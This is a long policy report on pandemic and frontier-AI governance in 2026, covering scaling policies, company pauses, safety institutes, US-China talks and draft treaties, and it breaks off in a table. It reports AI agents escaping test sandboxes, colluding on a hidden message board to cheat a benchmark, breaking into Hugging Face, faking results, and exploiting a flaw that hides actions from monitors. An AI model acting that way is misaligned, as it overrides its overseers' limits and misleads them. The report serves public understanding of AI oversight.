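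The Panel had asked for a pandemic treaty within six months. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement four years later, in May 2025, and no country has yet been able to sign it. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* explains that countries can't sign or ratify it until there is an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to take effect.

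Under the planned bargain, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous germs, and participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their output of vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as a donation. Poorer countries have good reason to insist on something in return. In 2007 Indonesia withheld bird flu samples because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines it could not afford. In November 2021, scientists in southern Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant, and other governments responded with travel bans.

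Enforcing the exchange is the hard part. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Poorer countries object that nobody could then tell which companies owed them anything. Moderna's experience supports open access, since the company settled on its vaccine's design within two days of the genome's publication. But requiring users to register and accept standard terms need not add much delay compared with the weeks lost in 2020.

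*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the campaign group Third World Network, reports that in September delegates were still discussing which germs the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. In November, governments reaffirmed that they aim to finish in time for WHO's annual assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Even if they succeed, countries will begin signing more than seven years after WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency.

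### A vaccine in 100 days

In 2021 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, endorsed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of an international emergency. CEPI leads much of the vaccine work. It wants scientists to develop and test prototype vaccines in advance for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic, so that if a new virus emerged from one of those families, they would only have to adapt the prototype. It also wants trial sites and factories on standby.

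The 100-day target is very demanding. Pfizer's large trial alone took 105 days to produce its first results. A 100-day vaccine would probably need emergency authorisation based on smaller trials and on experience with its prototype, so regulators would have to accept more uncertainty. The approach should work best for viruses that resemble known ones, and an attacker might choose or design one that does not. Even if the target were met, the wait for a vaccine would be dangerous. Countries had reported more than 150,000 COVID-19 deaths by 20 April 2020, 100 days after the virus's genome was published.

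CEPI sought $3.5 billion for its 2022–2026 programme, or $700 million a year, and donors pledged about $1.5 billion at its main fundraising summit in March 2022. In August 2025 the American government cancelled nearly $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna had produced quickly for COVID-19.

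## AI companies in 2026: incidents, pauses and broken pledges

A handful of private companies make the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI, and they wrote most of the early safety rules for themselves. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents. These policies describe levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help a beginner make a biological weapon, and list the safeguards each level requires. If a model reaches a level before the safeguards are ready, the company is supposed to stop until they are.

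This is a sensible response to the Collingridge dilemma, because a company can decide what it will do about a danger without knowing when the danger will arrive. But companies set these rules themselves, so they can also change them.

### The promise to pause

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing both development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The policy had some practical effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological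 weapons.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the general promise to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy relies instead on a safety roadmap and risk reports, with provision for outside review. It lists its recommendations for the whole industry separately, and an appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

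When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Its main argument for dropping the promise was that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence over how the technology developed. The company also argued that tests often can't settle whether a model has crossed a danger level, and that no single firm may be able to provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by a major government.

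Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, read a draft of the policy and worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Making a pause depend on having a lead creates another problem. If two companies are level, and each would pause only if it were ahead, neither pauses, even if both think the next model is too dangerous. This is the assurance problem from the economics of global public goods. It is worst when the race is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

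Anthropic at least changed its promise openly, and OpenAI had already made an exception for rivals. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is reasonable, but it implies that voluntary promises cannot restrain several companies in a close race. The promises are also easy to change. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July.

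### The Hugging Face incident

That same month, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The agents were supposed to stay in isolated environments, but they got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

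The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. Most of the agents had already found the expected answer by cheating. They continued the intrusion because they had read online that the scorer would also check how they had solved the task. OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check this, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

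OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend a total of six days at the company examining what had happened. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI reports that some agents refused to take part and that a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The outside investigation makes these findings more credible, though six days is a short time to study 1,200 agents.

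Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack and blamed an autonomous AI agent without knowing whose it was. The date it cut off the agents' access comes from the blogger Philipp Dubach, and the other dates come from OpenAI.

| Date in July 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
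|---|---|---|
| 11 | Agents get into Hugging Face's production systems | 0 |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 2 |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 19 | An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation | 8 |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 9 |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement | 10 |

Ten days is short compared with the delays for treaties, but agents can do a lot of damage in that time. After losing access to Hugging Face, these agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster there.

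OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The managers who dealt with it could have stopped the tests, but they did not know how significant the message board was, so they had the damaged system rebuilt and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

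OpenAI has software that looks for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning its models write out as they work, but it was not monitoring these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, the company had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. The software might do much worse with a new kind of attack, or with a model that wrote down less of its reasoning.

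### How long other victims waited

The Australian government took much longer to learn of a case involving Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. The access took place on 18 June, and the government found out 84 days later, on 10 September. Hugging Face could protect itself within days because it caught the intruders, but a victim that doesn't notice an intrusion depends on the developer to find and admit it.

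Anthropic also disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, some of them as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency. In September it disclosed a fourth hacking incident, Reuters reported. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

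Nobody knows how many incidents companies have missed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. A company that looks harder will find more incidents, so a high count may be a sign of honesty. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with the right to run the models involved and study their training data. Countries already use independent investigators for air crashes, because an airline has an incentive to blame other causes.

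### What the companies stopped

The companies did stop some of their work. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. The table also includes a pause that Anthropic described in a post on 31 August and a cancelled release that Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

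| Company | Trigger | What stopped | Length and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face incident | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; the large run was still on hold on 26 August |
| Anthropic, August | Followed the breaches it disclosed in July | External hacking tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
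| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | The model's public release, planned for October | Shelved in late September |

OpenAI's September pause is the clearest example of how quickly a company can stop. It halted most work with its best models within days of a fairly minor escape, without waiting for a regulator or a treaty. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company admitting that the agents escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found,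 restricted internet access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use undetected by its monitors.

OpenAI set these conditions itself and decided that it had met them. On 23 October, it announced that training had resumed 22 days earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood had published a review, based on a pilot earlier in the year, that identified several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

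The pauses were also much shorter than biologists' seven-month pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. Competition helps explain the difference. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose about an eighth of that lead by pausing for 11 days, but a six-month pause would leave it three months behind. Companies can therefore pause long enough to fix a known fault, but probably not long enough to solve a difficult research problem, unless their rivals pause too.

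Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was more precautionary, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before releasing the model. But customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back. It is less clear that a company would withhold a model that its customers liked but that endangered other people.

Holding back a release also does nothing about the dangers of models used inside the company. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal use only, and it did the damage during a test. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning only on models meant for release, so it had to quarantine the research model separately.

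### Amodei's case for going slower

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to turn these separate pauses into a plan for the whole industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. This was a marked change from February, when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because its rivals might not pause.

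His first reason is that AI systems have begun to help build their successors, which could make progress much faster. His second is the Hugging Face incident. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that within six to twelve months, more powerful agents could take over large numbers of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks slowing down might give researchers an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. They could use that time to study current models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

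A slowdown helps only if researchers use the time well and if what they learn from today's models applies to stronger ones. Amodei is confident about both, but he has no direct evidence for the second.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
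2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei accepts that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, which he expects to be much harder.

The order makes sense, because companies are more likely to accept a shared limit if outsiders can confirm that their rivals are keeping to it. But Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips. That gives the Chinese government little reason to join the third step, and American companies a reason to abandon the second if China catches up.

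OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies need to pace frontier development and promised to give evaluators access too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That is a much weaker proposal and would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

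ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that a company can hold back a model without a common plan, but this approach leaves each company to judge its own risks. OpenAI had just shown the danger of this by restarting tests while some of its staff knew about warning signs that the decision-makers had not understood.

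Other critics objected to Amodei's position in the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse but asks why the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement to slow down could protect its lead. This is a good reason to want somebody else to set the limits, though it doesn't make Amodei wrong about the danger. Anthropic could also lose from a slowdown. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that the company's call for restraint is in tension with its planned share offering, since investors will expect it to grow.

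### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic began to carry out the first step about a month after the essay. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. By then the company had also signed a voluntary White House accord in which AI firms pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing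 what was removed.

These terms are much stronger than those for Anthropic's other evaluators. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. The terms are also better than evaluators might have expected a few weeks earlier. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The conflict between secrecy and outside review is hard to avoid, since details of how a company trains a model may be both commercially valuable and essential to judging the model's risks.

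Anthropic has at least started to keep its promise. OpenAI has let METR and Redwood in for shorter reviews. These exposed faults, but they fall short of the permanent presence that Altman promised. In both companies, managers choose the evaluators and can presumably replace them. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it for money, and this financial independence will matter more as the work grows. But even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to soften a harsh report if they could lose access because of it.

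Evaluators can detect problems and help judge them, but they also cannot force a company to act. The METR team could have had a large effect if it had found out in May what OpenAI's staff had seen and had told senior managers or the public. But if a company read such a warning and carried on, the evaluators could do little more than publish their objections.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for AI laws and describes what Anthropic has done voluntarily. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and that competition can improve their choices. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

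The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this tactic but thinks the strategy behind it is a bad bargain. Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence its rivals, which encourages them to go faster, and he considers even its own standards "woefully inadequate". Recruitment can spread cheap practices that employees admire, but a long pause is expensive and unattractive to investors, so companies are unlikely to copy one unless a law or agreement covers them all.

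## What governments have built for AI

Since 2023, governments have set up institutes and panels, held talks and passed laws to deal with frontier AI. Most of the new bodies detect and assess dangers. A few can enforce rules, but none can order a dangerous system stopped worldwide.

### Testing the models

Britain built the first AI safety institute in about seven months. In April 2023 the government announced a taskforce with an initial £100 million, and that November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. It renamed this the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, while the secretariat of the Biological Weapons Convention has four posts. Several other governments followed, and in 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed a network to share testing methods.

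The British institute's staff test whether models can help with hacking or biological weapons, and they try to get past the models' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets a model to answer a whole range of dangerous questions, in this case about biology. They needed about 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second. Safeguards can improve quickly, but the testers eventually got past those of every system they examined.

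The institute sees many leading models before release, but only because the companies agree to it. It cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or make a company fix a fault. Tests timed to a release can also miss models that companies use only internally.

### Two scientific reports

Governments need to judge how serious test results are. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is meant to give them a shared account of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. It summarises research without recommending policies. It found that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a model that behaves well in an institute's test may behave differently afterwards. The United States declined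 to back this edition, according to Time.

The United Nations has a separate panel of 40 scientists and other experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July, warns above all that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It also describes a version of the Collingridge dilemma, in which clear evidence may come too late for governments to act on it.

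The General Assembly had asked the panel to assess existing research, not to run experiments. Its members had less than five months to cover seven areas, from the economy and security to human rights and child safety. Their warning is therefore an expert judgement about a broad trend, which no single measurement could confirm. The British jailbreak results are a reason to treat the warning with some care, since safeguards against one kind of misuse improved a great deal in six months. But a safeguard that experts can break in seven hours is still a weak defence if the model can do much more harm than its predecessor.

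The two reports agree on a lot, but they don't independently confirm each other, because they draw on much of the same research and Bengio also sits on the UN panel. The panel's advantage is political. Its members come from every UN region, so governments that might distrust a British-led project have less reason to dismiss the panel.

### Talks and promises

Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Their common starting point was the panel's report, which they had received only five days earlier. The dialogue cannot make binding rules, and its mandate excludes military uses. It gives a hearing to the many countries that have no frontier AI company but would suffer from an accident at one. The next dialogue will be in New York in May 2027.

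The White House accord of 29 September is not legally binding, though President Trump called it "morally binding". He signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

The accord may help a little with the assurance problem, because each company can see that its main American rivals have made the same public promises. But a company that breaks its promise faces no set penalty, and Chinese developers have promised nothing. The accord also lets companies improve their models as fast as they like. Outside auditors could tell the public how well a company manages its risks, but the accord gives nobody the power to act on a bad audit.

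### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have the most advanced AI industries, so an agreement between them would matter more than any other. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

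The Chinese commerce ministry said China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Officials from both countries had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but no second round followed.

The United States and China plan to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (SI), President Trump's preferred name for AI, and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The White House published it on 25 September, after Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington. A Chinese government spokesperson confirmed that China was willing to continue the talks, according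 to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Neither government has published a threshold for sending a warning. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Bessent has since said only that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. Nearly two months after the announcement, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

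Such a channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose agents from an American company escape during a test and break into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might think the American government was attacking, and a quick explanation could stop them from retaliating. But American officials can't explain an incident they don't know about, and OpenAI itself needed more than a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its agents. The channel will therefore be slow unless companies have to quickly report escapes to their own governments.

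A useful threshold could be fairly simple. Each government could promise to report any uncontrolled intrusion by one of its country's AI systems into the other country's networks within 24 hours of learning about it. Both might hesitate because admitting an accident can reveal a secret model's capabilities.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese statement promised more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

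The officials' AI dialogue was a separate meeting. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's United Daily News, dates it to 27 November and names Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng as the leaders of the first round. It is still unconfirmed whether the second round took place. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had expected the dialogue to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be useful even without inspections, because each country benefits if the other's tests catch a model that might escape.

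The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent announced a more ambitious agreement that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved", according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major.

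In 2024 Biden and Xi made a narrower written promise that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers much more, but an army could satisfy it by having an officer approve whatever the software recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines this way unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make.

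Trade quarrels could also interrupt the dialogue. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the American government restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. Bessent and He are senior enough to settle things quickly, which is a good reason to have the trade negotiators handle AI. But if the trade talks collapse, the safety talks may end too. In 2024 China suspended arms control talks with the United States to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan.

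### What the EU and American states can enforce

The European Union's AI Act has the strongest enforcement powers of any law written for frontier AI. Since August 2025 it has required developers to document how their general-purpose models work. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs to this group.

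On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €50 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.5 billion, which is large enough to change its behaviour.

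The Commission does not appear to have used these powers yet to fine a developer or withdraw a model. It may have requested documents without announcing it, and a first case could easily take more than a few months to prepare.

The law's limited coverage is a bigger problem than its penalties. It applies mainly to models that companies put on the market in Europe, and it exempts military use and most research done before a model reaches the market. It probably would not have covered the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

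Some American states have filled part of the gap left by the federal government. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow safety plans. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with tens of billions in sales.

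Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits by law. How much this achieves will depend on what the auditors can see and what they check. If they only check whether a company follows its own safety plan, a company that follows a weak plan would pass. AI auditors also have no physical material to measure, as nuclear inspectors do with plutonium.

These state laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His administration argues that companies shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules. A single national law would solve that problem, but blocking state laws without passing one would leave AI companies with almost no binding duties in the United States.

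### Who could stop a dangerous system

No government has tried to stop a frontier AI system during an emergency, so what existing powers would allow is partly legal guesswork.

| Who | What they could order | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Restrict a model or withdraw it from the market | Covers the European market, and not training or internal use elsewhere |
| American federal government | No general shutdown power written for AI; it would have to adapt emergency, export or court powers | Courts could block an order at home, and foreign operators could ignore it |
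| Chinese internet regulator | Suspend a service in China | Cannot shut down a foreign company's servers |
| UN Security Council | Measures that bind every country | The United States and China each have a veto |
| The developer | Shut down its own copies | Cannot recall a model that others have already downloaded |

In July the companies themselves stopped the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. They did not need a government's permission, which probably saved time. But this works only if the developer is willing to act and still controls the system.

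An AI system that had spread to rented computers in several countries would be much harder to stop. Protection would then depend on the slowest country, as it does with polio. Suppose the system has copies in ten countries, and each government has an independent 90 per cent chance of shutting down its copies within a day. The chance that all ten succeed is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Governments could improve these odds by deciding beforehand whom to call at each large data centre and what evidence would justify a shutdown. The Washington–Beijing channel could be a start, but so far its announced purpose is to warn, not to coordinate a response.

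### The case for moving slowly

The American government's main objection to binding AI rules is that the country would lose its lead. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good" but in need of watching. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, citing Fox News, reports that he also said he and Xi both want regulations, so it is hard to tell what he would accept. Bessent argues that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says attackers already use.

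This is a serious argument against burdensome rules that bind only American companies, but a much weaker one against a duty to report escapes, which would hardly slow anyone down. A lead over China also does not protect people from an American company's own agents.

Critics of regulation are right that delay can lead to deaths. If a new medical AI model would save 10,000 lives a year, delaying it six months for a safety review would mean 5,000 deaths it could have prevented. The review is still worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an accident that kills a million people by one percentage point, because that saves an expected 10,000 lives. If it lowers the chance by only a tenth of a point, it saves an expected 1,000 and does more harm than good. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably, so people who agree on all the published evidence can still reasonably disagree about the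 review.

Rules can also go out of date before they take effect. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, covered particular uses of AI and had almost nothing on general-purpose models. Legislators added rules for these models later, and ChatGPT appeared while they were still negotiating. The threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations is becoming a poorer guide to how capable a model is, since developers now also improve results by giving models more computing time to answer. In July 2026 the EU postponed separate duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

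This is good evidence against writing technical details into law, but weak evidence against giving officials powers they can adapt. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, somewhat like the way members of the ozone treaty can tighten its limits without a new treaty.

Some opponents also fear that large companies will capture their regulators. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, and critics suspected that licences would keep out smaller rivals. A $5 million audit would equal half the annual sales of a company that sells $10 million a year, but 0.025 per cent of the sales of one that sells $20 billion. California limits this problem by imposing its main duties only on developers with annual sales above $500 million.

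Regulators have a harder time staying independent of AI companies when they get most of their information from those companies and hire from the same small pool of experts. But a fully voluntary system makes this dependence worse, because officials then also need the companies' goodwill to get access to their models.

### How long the rules took

The lag for AI depends heavily on which warning counts as the first. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people might be unable to stop a machine pursuing the wrong purpose. Bostrom argued the point at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

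The EU's duties that took effect in August 2025 were the first binding safety rules for the most capable general-purpose models. China's rules on public chatbots took effect two years earlier, but they deal mostly with content. The first rules therefore came 65 years after Wiener's warning, 11 years after Bostrom's book, and a little over two years after the 2023 statement. Counting from 2023 gives the fairest comparison with the other cases, because Wiener and Bostrom were writing about machines that nobody yet knew how to build. It also makes governments look better, because it leaves out the years when they could have used the earlier warnings to prepare.

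The Commission's new powers could become the first working check on compliance, just over three years after the 2023 statement. That will happen, and the second lag will end, only when officials have used the powers to find out whether a company is following the rules.

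## A proposal to slow frontier AI under an agreement that rivals can check

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier".

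The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by the time the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the idea and that Meta declined to comment.

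The signatories want the means to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this let people sign even if they doubted that a slowdown was needed. It also made the letter easy for the companies to support.

The American government already had one way to delay or suspend a model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted access to finished models, but they did not stop anyone from training new ones, and they did not bind developers in other countries.

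Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do. But several companies say publicly that they would slow down if their rivals did, which fits the milder assurance problem better. If they mean it, reliable checks might be enough. If they would rather race while everyone else holds back, an agreement also needs penalties.

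### A draft treaty and a study of how to check one

People have been drafting agreements of this kind for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wrote a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think superintelligence built any time soon could well cause human extinction. Their agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence from being built, possibly for decades.

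Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is easier to count. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to hand over its code and data for review, and an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission.

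The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model needs extra safety measures. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the upper limit by mid-2025. The agreement would therefore stop companies from training new frontier models, though people could keep using existing ones.

Members would also have to put any large group of AI chips in a site that inspectors can visit. The draft defines a large group as more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find and declare every such group.

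*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could check compliance with whatever rules they choose. It is a working paper led by RAND and had not yet gone through peer review.

| | Scher and colleagues' draft | Baker and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|
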